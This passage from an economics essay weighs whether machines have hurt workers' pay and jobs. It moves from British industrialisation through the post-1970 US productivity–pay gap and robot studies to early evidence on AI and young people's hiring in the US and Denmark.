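| More capital per worker | From the 1830s | Yes | Owners willing to invest, and a railway boom |
| End of the hand trades | 1820s to 1860s | Yes | Other work for the next generation |
| New tasks and products | Widespread after about 1850 | Only partly | Growing markets, some secured by empire |
| Factory laws | 1833 and 1847 | Yes, but only in textile mills | Acts of Parliament |
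| Unions, votes and labour law | Mainly 1867–1875 | No | Political campaigns |
| Schooling | After 1870 | No | Public money and compulsion |
| Fewer births | From the 1870s | No | Decisions by families |
| Cheap imported food | Mostly after 1870 | Very little | Free trade and American land |

Only the first two causes are nearly automatic. A profitable machine gives its owner the money and the incentive to buy more, and it drives out the hand trade whatever Parliament decides. Neither process has a fixed speed. If inventions had arrived faster after 1840, capital might have fallen behind again, and new groups of hand workers might have pulled the average wage down for longer.

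New tasks are harder to classify. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that engineers and employers choose whether to build machines that replace people or machines that give them new things to do. That was true of some decisions, but railways in 1840 had to employ drivers and signalmen because machines could not yet do those jobs. No law or custom guaranteed that the next invention would leave as much work for people.

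Political choices and luck mattered more after 1860, when British wages were growing faster than output. They also affected things that wage figures don't measure. A mill owner could have gone on employing eight-year-olds while adult wages rose, and until Parliament changed the law, a well-paid coal miner could go to prison for leaving his job.

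## Did computers and robots break the link after 1970?

American pay grew roughly in step with output for about a century, then fell behind in the 1970s, while computers were spreading through offices and robots through car plants. In early 1998 a typical American worker's hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, was slightly lower than in early 1973, although output per hour had risen by 24 per cent. These figures come from *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026), a series kept by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. It counts benefits as well as wages and covers production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about 80 per cent of the workforce. Pay has risen since 1998, but between the end of 1979 and early 2026 it rose only 34 per cent, while productivity rose 93 per cent.

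Productivity growth slowed too. The Economic Innovation Group's *The American Worker* (2024) finds that productivity grew more than 50 per cent faster between 1950 and 1980 than it has since, and pay grew more than twice as fast. Pay growth would therefore have slowed even if pay had kept up with productivity.

### What the gap is made of

The size of the gap depends on what one compares. The table uses figures from EPI's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*. The first and last rows are compounded from its yearly rates.

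| United States, 1979–2019 | Total rise |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | 86% |
| Output per hour, less wear and tear on capital | 72% |
| The same, adjusted for consumer prices | 60% |
| Mean hourly pay with benefits | 48% |
| Median hourly pay with benefits | 16% |
| Median hourly wage alone | 15% |

The biggest drop is between the mean and the median. If five people earn $10, $15, $20, $30 and $50 an hour, the mean is $25 and the median, the pay of the person in the middle, is $20. If the best-paid person's pay doubles, the mean rises to $35 and the median stays at $20. Similarly, American wages rose by 160 per cent for the top 1 per cent of earners and by 26 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent. EPI attributes 62 per cent of the gap between the second row and median pay to growing inequality of pay, 19 per cent to the falling labour share and 19 per cent to prices. Benefits made almost no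 difference to the median worker.

Prices matter for the same reason they did with cloth and bread in the 1830s. Computers and other equipment became much cheaper, which held down the price index for everything the economy produces, but households spend most of their money on other things.

The economist Robert Lawrence started with a more alarming comparison, in which output per hour more than doubled after 1970 while production workers' wages hardly changed, and accounted for nearly all of the gap. *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (Strain, 2019) lists his steps. Adjusting wages by output prices removed 35 per cent of the gap. Adding managers and professionals and using a broader measure of earnings removed 30 per cent. Subtracting depreciation and making related changes to the productivity figure removed 20 per cent, and counting benefits removed 8 per cent. By his measures,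 pay and productivity grew together until 2001.

That is a good answer to whether employers, taken together, still pay for labour in line with what it produces, but a poor guide to what happened to the typical worker, because a manager's salary raises the average without making a machinist any richer. ITIF (2017) makes a similar case from an official study of 183 industries, in which switching to output prices narrowed the gap, but did not close it, in 87 per cent of the industries that had one.

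Lawrence's date of 2001 fits the official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* shows that mean hourly pay in American business grew more slowly than productivity, by 0.63 percentage points a year from 1973 to 1990 and by 0.68 in the 1990s. Prices accounted for nearly all of this gap. From 2000 to 2015 the gap was 1.13 points a year, and the falling labour share accounted for more than half of it. On the measure that Autor and Kausik quote, the labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Early in 2026 the Bureau reported a share of 54.1 per cent, a record low according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. The 2019 and 2026 figures may not be comparable, because the level of the share depends on which sectors and kinds of income it covers.

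Pay can also fall behind productivity while productivity growth is still raising it. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, whose results Strain reports, looked at whether pay grew faster when productivity did. Between 1975 and 2015, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with an extra 0.73 points of growth in median pay, after allowing for unemployment. For production and non-supervisory workers, the figure was 0.53. They conclude that productivity growth was still raising typical pay while other factors were lowering it. EPI replied that small changes to their treatment of unemployment substantially weaken some of these results.

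### The same computers in other countries

Britain adopted the same machines but had a different outcome. *Have Productivity and Pay Decoupled in the UK?* (Teichgräber and Van Reenen, 2022) finds that mean hourly pay, including benefits, rose at the same rate as productivity between 1981 and 2019. Median wages rose by 62 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for productivity. Growing inequality explains 14 points of this 25-point difference, and growth in benefits, which wages exclude, explains another 8. Much of that growth came from employers' payments to cover deficits in old pension schemes, so it may have done little for the people then at work.

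The timing is awkward for anyone who blames computers:

| Britain, growth per year | Productivity | Mean pay with benefits | Median wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1996 | 2.38% | 1.61% | 1.51% |
| 1996–2007 | 2.28% | 3.38% | 2.25% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.17% |

Between 1996 and 2007, when the internet reached nearly every office, median wages kept up with productivity and mean pay grew faster. After 2007 British pay stalled because productivity stalled. The average income of the self-employed rose by about 50 per cent between 1981 and 2019, while employees' pay rose by about 80 per cent. The self-employed fell behind in the 1980s and again after 2002. The gap arose partly because more of the self-employed were working alone and for fewer hours.

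Autor and Kausik also have figures for eleven other rich countries, including Germany, France, Japan and Britain. On average, the labour share in these countries rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, by 0.06 per cent a year, so computers do not force it down everywhere.

### Routine, skilled and manual work

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that a computer's effect on a job depends on whether somebody can write the work down as a series of steps. A bank's computer can post payments to accounts by following fixed rules, so the bank needs fewer clerks. It also gives a loan analyst better figures, which makes her judgement more valuable. It cannot clean the office, so the cleaner keeps his job, but he may face competition from former clerks who can't find other work.

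This describes the change in American jobs fairly well. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) summarises how employment moved out of factory and clerical work into better-paid managerial, professional and technical jobs and into worse-paid services. Over the same decades, the real wages of less-educated workers stagnated or fell. A clerk with a degree had a fair chance of moving to a better-paid job, while a machine operator who had left school at eighteen was more likely to move to a worse-paid one.

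### How much of the inequality came from automation?

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and estimated what share of its tasks each group lost to machines between 1980 and 2016. They count a group as losing many tasks if it did a lot of routine work in industries whose labour share was falling. For example, if a group did half its work in an industry where machines replaced a fifth of that work, and nothing changed elsewhere, it lost a tenth of its tasks.

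Acemoglu and colleagues then checked whether the groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth. They found that when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. According to Acemoglu (2022), automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in wage differences between groups since 1980. The share is about half when the calculation also allows displaced workers to compete for other groups' jobs. Adding new tasks to the simpler calculation raises the estimate to between 67 and 84 per cent.

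The pattern is strong, but the headline figure measures relative wages. A comparison between groups leaves out any gain that automation brought to everybody, such as cheaper goods, so a group whose relative wages fell by 12 per cent could have seen a smaller fall in real wages, or even a rise. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and use a fuller model to estimate real wages, but those estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

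The 500 groups also do not capture all inequality. Two men of the same age, race and schooling can earn very different amounts, and the gains of the top 1 per cent, which did much to separate the mean from the median, have little to do with routine work. Half of the change between groups is therefore much less than half of the growth in inequality, and it does not directly measure the gap between pay and productivity.

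The harder problem is that Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred much of the automation from falling labour shares, which can also fall when a company moves work abroad, raises its prices or breaks a union. They tested several of these other causes and found that these mattered much less. But routine factory workers were also the most exposed to imports and to the decline of unions, so some of the losses attributed to automation probably had other causes.

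### Robots in towns and in firms

Industrial robots are easier to count. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how fast those industries had adopted robots in Europe. Comparing areas by whether they had bought robots could have misled them, because a struggling industry might buy robots to survive. If car makers added twenty robots for every thousand workers, an area with a tenth of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and one with a hundredth would have 0.2.

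Areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and pay. After allowing for trade between areas, the study estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages nationally by 0.42 per cent and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. Manual workers in factories lost most, and Acemoglu finds that wages fell mainly among the lowest-paid 70 per cent of workers.

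These effects are serious for a car town but tiny for the country as a whole. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In that period productivity rose by 27 per cent in EPI's series and typical pay by 13 per cent, so pay would have needed to be about 13 per cent higher to match productivity. A wage loss of 0.42 per cent from robots explains about a thirtieth of that gap.

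Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers by 2014, compared with 1.6 in America. But when Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar method to Germany for 1994 to 2014, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), they found no effect on total employment. Factories in exposed areas shed jobs, about two for each robot in an earlier version of the study, but business services added as many. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation, and the factories cut back by hiring fewer young people, much as English bootmaking had done. Machine operators with middling qualifications earned less than they would have otherwise, and labour's share of income fell in the exposed areas.

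Studies of individual firms give even more favourable results. *Robots and Firms*, by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021), followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and their employment by about 10 per cent, while labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. A study of adopters would find a 10 per cent gain in employment, even though the industry had lost ten jobs. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in France, where 598 out of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters hired more people, but their competitors lost business, and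 an increase of 20 percentage points in an industry's use of robots was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in its employment. Firms that buy robots may also have been growing already. The regional and industry studies are the better guide to what robots do to workers, because they include people at the firms that lost business.

### New kinds of work since 1940

New tasks had helped wages to recover in the nineteenth century, so it matters whether they kept appearing. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) looked for them in the lists of job titles that American census clerks use to classify people's answers. Each edition adds titles, such as mental-health counsellor or wind turbine technician. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of job that the census had not listed in 1940.

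A new job title can describe an old job, and the 60 per cent figure does not show whether new work made up for the jobs lost to machines. Where the new work appeared is more revealing. Between 1940 and 1980 much of it was in factories and offices, at middling pay. After 1980 most of it was in well-paid professions, and some was in badly paid services. Someone without a degree could move into new office work in 1955, but would probably have needed one in 1995.

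Autor and colleagues also compared the text of patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and which tasks it involves, to separate inventions that add to an occupation's output from inventions that do its work. The first kind raised demand for the occupation, and the second lowered it. After 1980 the negative effect grew, but the positive one did not.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from national accounts in *Automation and New Tasks*. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation lowered the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017 the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 per cent. Over those thirty years the difference reduced the demand for labour by about a tenth, not counting any gain from higher productivity. They again inferred automation from labour shares within industries, so the patents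 are useful as separate evidence.

### Trade, unions, large firms and schools

The United States lost more jobs to Chinese imports than to robots. A 2016 study by Acemoglu, Autor and others estimated that the imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, while the estimates in *Robots and Jobs* imply that robots had eliminated about 400,000 by 2007. But Chinese imports surged only after typical pay had been flat for a quarter of a century, so they cannot have started the stagnation.

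Policy changed at about the right time to help explain the gap between productivity and median pay. EPI argues that from the late 1970s American governments tolerated higher unemployment to restrain inflation, let the minimum wage lag, and did little as employers grew more hostile to unions. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, attribute more than half of the gap to high unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalisation on terms that suited companies. EPI attributes another 20 per cent to half a dozen smaller causes, including contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. These estimates probably count some losses twice, since a factory that moves abroad both weakens its union and raises local unemployment.

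These shares conflict less directly with Acemoglu and Restrepo's than they seem to, because they divide up the gap between productivity and median pay, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's divide up the differences between groups. The years from 1995 to 2000, however, favour the emphasis on unemployment. Companies were investing heavily in computers, jobs were plentiful, and median pay rose by 1.09 per cent a year, compared with 0.07 per cent a year between 1979 and 1995, according to EPI.

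Stansbury and Summers made a more general version of this argument, which Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes. If technical progress had caused the inequality, the gap should have widened most when productivity was growing fastest, and they found little sign of that. Their finding is evidence against the idea that highly productive machines left workers behind, but it is weaker evidence against the effect of "so-so" automation, which displaces people while adding little to output. A decade or two of such automation would produce both slow productivity growth and poor wages, and America had both for much of the period after 1973.

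Market power explains the labour share better than it explains wage differences. Teichgräber and Van Reenen review research which found that the share stayed steady in the typical American firm but fell overall because large firms, which pay a smaller share of their income to workers, took over more of the market. If machines had been replacing people evenly across industry, the typical firm's share should have fallen too. However, large firms also automate the most, and the French firms that bought robots were large, so automation may have helped them grow.

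Slower growth in schooling probably widened the gap between graduates and everyone else considerably. Goldin and Katz argue that American colleges stopped keeping up with the demand for educated workers around 1980, and Equitable Growth's commentator thinks this contributed far more to the gap than any change in technology. Slower growth in schooling cannot explain why the labour share fell after 2000, or why the top 1 per cent pulled so far ahead of other graduates.

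### Who lost?

The case for the Luddite thesis is strongest for Americans without degrees who did routine work. Machines took over much of their work, new mid-level jobs became scarce, and many earned less in real terms than people like them had earned before. The thesis fails for workers on average, since mean American pay rose by nearly half between 1979 and 2019 and British pay kept up with output. The typical American, however, gained much less than output per hour would have allowed. EPI puts the shortfall at $9 an hour in 2019, assuming output would have grown just as fast if pay had been shared differently. Computers probably caused part of that shortfall, but the German and British figures make it hard to believe they caused most of it.

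The harm also lasted for much of a working life. Typical American pay rose slightly above its 1973 level in the late 1970s but soon fell back. It did not pass that level for good until 1998, when a factory worker who had been thirty in 1973 was fifty-five.

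## What has AI done to jobs and pay so far?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI widely known, in November 2022. Four years later the American unemployment rate was 4 per cent, and there had been no job losses on the scale of the collapse of hand spinning. But young people looking for office work seem to have had a harder time than others their age, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

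### The American figures

| United States | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | November 2026 |
| Average monthly gain in jobs | 71,000 | 2026 to November |
| Real hourly earnings | down 0.5% in a year | September 2026 |
| Output per hour | up 2.1% in a year | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share of business output | 52.8% | Second quarter of 2026 |

U.S. hiring has been weak. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 86,000. Officials also took 78,000 jobs off their earlier counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Slow job growth need not mean that employers want fewer workers. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent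 average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

Real pay has fallen slightly. Hourly earnings rose 3.2 per cent over the year to September, while consumer prices rose 3.7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026). In February, real hourly pay was still 1.2 per cent higher than a year before, according to the bureau's monthly series. It turned down within a few months, which looks more like the effect of a burst of inflation than of a gradual change in how people work.

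Productivity is growing at its normal rate. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the same yearly average since late 2019 and since 1947. Growth was slower between 2007 and 2019, at 1.5 per cent a year, so AI may have helped to bring it back to normal, but the average since late 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT's release.

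The labour share is the most striking of these figures. At 52.8 per cent, it is the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). It would be easy to read this as proof that AI is taking income from workers, but the parts of the calculation suggest otherwise. The labour share equals the real product wage divided by productivity. In the year to the second quarter, hourly pay with benefits in American business rose 3.6 per cent, the price of what businesses produced rose 4.7 per cent, and output per hour rose 2.1 per cent. The share therefore changed by a factor of

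1.036 ÷ 1.047 ÷ 1.021 = 0.969,

which is a fall of about 3 per cent, or from roughly 54.5 to 52.8 per cent of output. Productivity growth was average, and what was unusual was that pay did not keep up even with prices. Output prices rose especially fast in the second quarter, at an annual rate of 7.1 per cent. AI may have contributed to the longer decline in the share since 2000, but it is an unlikely cause of that jump in prices.

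Workers' share of output probably fell again over the summer. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that the labour cost of each unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent, so the share fell unless output prices dropped at least as fast. But a single quarter is a poor guide, because productivity growth varies widely, from an annual rate of 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

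### Fewer openings for the young

The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026 using data from ADP, which handles other firms' payrolls. Their main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They used an earlier study's ratings to sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

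Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent.

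The difference in young people's employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI came from hiring rather than from more dismissals. Since 2022 people of all ages have become less likely to start or leave a job. Among the young, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The measure picks up a change in hiring quickly because almost everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 had grown too old for that age group by June 2026.

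Brynjolfsson and colleagues also studied how people use AI, using data that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes on what users ask Claude to do. The data are sorted by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment did worse in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase on this measure was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Where users mostly worked with the model, young people's employment did not fall in the same way, and workers in their forties did slightly better, as one would expect if AI were replacing junior workers and assisting senior ones. However, the data come from the users of one company's products, and Claude itself did the sorting.

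Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and old workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in the more exposed jobs, whatever their age. The payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of the income in well-paid office jobs, so the loss in total pay could be larger than the data show. Employers are also slow to cut salaries, and a fall in demand for labour may affect hiring years before it affects pay.

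### Is AI the cause?

When ChatGPT was released, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, technology companies were recovering from a pandemic hiring boom, many offices had gone remote, and students had missed months of school. Any of these could also have reduced hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for several of these causes when they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table gives their results for workers aged 22 to 25, with ranges for sampling error calculated from their standard errors.

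| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make no difference to the result. High rates hit construction hard, for example, but AI can do little construction work. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affect overall employment but doubt that they explain the fall in entry-level hiring. However, their measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher borrowing costs affected office work in 2022.

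Allowing for education halves the gap, but this is hard to interpret because degrees and exposure to AI go together so closely. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. The lower estimate is better if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or if employers wanted fewer of them for some other reason. The higher estimate is better if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, because allowing for education then removes part of AI's own effect. Education cannot be the whole explanation, though, because even among jobs that few graduates hold, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed.

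Some of the decline also began too early for AI to explain it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the payroll data, employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed up to the middle of 2020, and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The end of a boom should only return employment to its earlier level, so the further loss is evidence for AI or some other lasting change. But few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release, so AI better explains why the gap widened in 2025 and 2026 than why it began.

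Remote work is the most serious rival explanation, because it could also have a lasting effect on beginners, who learn less when their colleagues are at home. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they allowed for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar method on payroll data, the link remained. The two causes may also be related, since firms that went remote seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later.

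The size of the gap depends heavily on the data as well. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data. It was 2 points, which could be chance, in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most on education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment grew 25 points faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones according to the survey, but 7 points slower according to the payroll data.

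Young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may have found similar work in a hospital or a government office outside the payroll sample. Or the survey may be misleading, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers in 2024. Without the weights, the survey's gap rises to about 5 points. ADP's sample also includes few very small firms, so it would miss people who went to work for start-ups. The direction of the result seems sound, since a Census Bureau working paper found a similar pattern in government employment records, sorted by age and industry. But applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

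### Denmark

Denmark lets researchers link survey answers to official records of each person's job, hours and earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers and workplaces whether they used AI chatbots, then compared how their earnings and hours changed. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among those who did not adopt chatbots from the change among those who did. If pay rose by 6 per cent in both groups, the estimated effect is zero, even if adopters were better paid to begin with.

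The estimated effect was close to zero, although most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot schemes and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. *Large language models, small labor market effects*, which reports the same research, rules out effects larger than 2 per cent after two years. The result holds for heavy users, for workplaces that invested substantially, and for early-career jobs.

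Many people did take on new tasks, such as producing content with AI or checking its output. Some users moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, though *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* finds too few of them to affect average earnings. These moves are the closest thing to a pay gain in these studies, but the people who made them may have been ambitious and would have found better jobs anyway.

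Young people's small share of total hours explains part of the contrast with the American results. If they do a tenth of a workplace's hours and it cuts those by 15 per cent, total hours fall by 1.5 per cent, too little for the Danish study to rule out. The lack of an effect in Danish early-career jobs is harder to reconcile with the American gap. It could mean that something other than AI closed those American jobs, or that Danish employers have responded differently.

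Comparing adopters with others also misses anything that happens to both. French manufacturers that bought robots took on staff while their competitors shrank, and a firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop recruiting graduates because it expects AI to do their work soon. We can't learn much about the long run from two years of data. Steam engines made their largest contribution to British productivity about a century after Watt's patent, and a firm that has given its staff a chatbot may not have changed how many people it needs.

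### Why the national totals look calm

Several groups have looked for AI's effects across the whole American workforce and found little. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports broad stability over the first 33 months. An update from June 2026, summarised in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of jobs was changing about as fast as it did after office computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, perhaps slightly faster at first.

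That comparison is only partly reassuring. Computers did not cause mass unemployment in the 1980s either, but over the following decades many Americans without degrees lost routine work and earned less, after inflation, than similar workers had before.

AI also appears to explain little of the rise in unemployment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, calculates that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against a wave of dismissals, but it cannot show whether employers are hiring fewer beginners. The underlying survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so neither figure includes graduates who have never worked.

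The affected group is also small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If employment among those workers had grown as it did among their peers, it would now be higher by 21 per cent of its 2022 level. The missing jobs therefore come to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would be easy to overlook among the other changes in national employment over four years. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that natural disasters, recessions and the seasons all affect unemployment and benefit claims, so neither measure can isolate the effect of something as spread out as AI adoption.

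There are also some signs of dismissals. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence in California unemployment insurance claims that college-educated workers in exposed jobs were losing them at higher rates. This pattern does not appear among young workers in the payroll data, and it is too early to say which source better reflects the country as a whole.

### What happened to the people who were not hired?

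If AI is behind the American gap, it has so far followed the gentler of the patterns set by earlier machines. In the exposed American occupations, pay has held up for people who have jobs, but getting hired has become harder. The old crafts in English bootmaking similarly shrank by taking on fewer young men, and German car plants adjusted to robots in much the same way. Hand-loom weaving, by contrast, took on new workers while pay collapsed.

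How much this harms people depends on what the others found instead. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators mostly did other work for similar pay, while the daughters of hand spinners often found no work. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds still fell by 2 per cent while employment in every older group grew. ADP's records cannot show what happened to the missing people, who may be working for firms outside the sample, still in education or unemployed. This gap also opened in less than four years, whereas bootmakers had half a century to adjust.

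To test the claim that displaced workers lose, researchers would need to follow individuals. They could compare people who left college in 2024 hoping for jobs exposed to AI with similar people who left in 2016. If the 2024 group earns clearly less at thirty, and the shortfall is larger than for other 2024 graduates, that would support the Luddite thesis for this generation, even if nobody was ever dismissed. If they earn as much in other occupations, the gap in the payroll data will reflect a move to different work with little loss.

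The claim about workers in general needs different evidence. Several years of unusually fast growth in output per hour and flat real pay would support it, particularly if the labour share fell most in the industries that used AI most. In 2026 real pay fell and the labour share reached a record low, but productivity growth was ordinary and inflation explains much of the fall in pay. If real wages recover as inflation subsides and then grow with productivity, that would count against the thesis. None of the studies so far measures whether work itself has become better or worse, though studying the new tasks in Denmark would be a good start.

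Four years is too short a period to show how long any harm will last, but the ages of the workers affected offer an early clue. If employers are only making beginners wait, the gap should stay among the youngest workers, and those who missed out should catch up later in their twenties. If the missed start does lasting damage, the gap should follow those workers as they get older. At ages 26 to 30 the gap is already 5 to 7 points, depending on which firms are included, though only the larger figure is clearly more than chance.

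## Can the record be carried over to rapid automation by AI?

For more than two centuries people have predicted that machines would leave too little work for everyone, and so far they have been wrong. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wrote that he hoped never to see machines such as sawmills, because they would take work from thousands of people. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace this fear from Mortimer's time to the present in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. By the late nineteenth century most economists had dropped the subject. In 1896 the economist Arthur Hadley observed that employment had grown conspicuously in the trades whose machinery had improved most.

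The fear of machines returned in the Depression. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing Americans faster than other employers could hire them, until the surplus older workers grew too old to work or died. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that unemployment at the time had "little to do with machines". By 1944 war production had brought American unemployment down to about 1 per cent.

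John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, was optimistic, although he often appears in lists of failed prophets. He blamed unemployment on "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes" and thought people would eventually be so well off that a fifteen-hour week would be enough. The trend supported him, since the American factory week had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that rate it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. The week stayed near 40 hours instead, so Keynes's mistake was to expect too much leisure rather than too few jobs.

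In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost without limit and need less and less labour. They asked for a guaranteed income. A government commission replied in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* quoted with approval a union leader who thought 2 per cent of the world's workers might be enough within thirty years, a period that has now passed.

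Such forecasts fail because people can list the jobs that a machine threatens but not the jobs that do not exist yet. An observer in 1820 could see the hand-loom weaver's trade shrinking but could not have known that the weaver's grandchildren might work as telegraph operators. Mokyr and colleagues think that people worrying about AI also fail to foresee new jobs, and that modern economists should be careful, since even Ricardo could misjudge machinery.

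### How much can the past prove?

The many warnings came from only a few separate cases. Clague, the committee of 1964 and Rifkin were all writing about the same country in the same century, so their errors are not three independent tests. More importantly, automation was only partial in every case so far. Machines took over some tasks and people moved to the rest. That experience can show that an economy adjusts when machines do half of the work, or even nine-tenths, but it includes no example of an economy in which machines can do all of it.

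Schneider and Vipond argue that the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on the right scale for rapid automation by AI. They point out that an economist in 1750 with modern statistical tools and excellent data on the recent past still could not have predicted the following century. If they are right, the calm decades after 1945 are a poor guide. The earlier precedent is not very comforting, since even Mokyr and colleagues, who are optimists, accept that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to reflect the gains.

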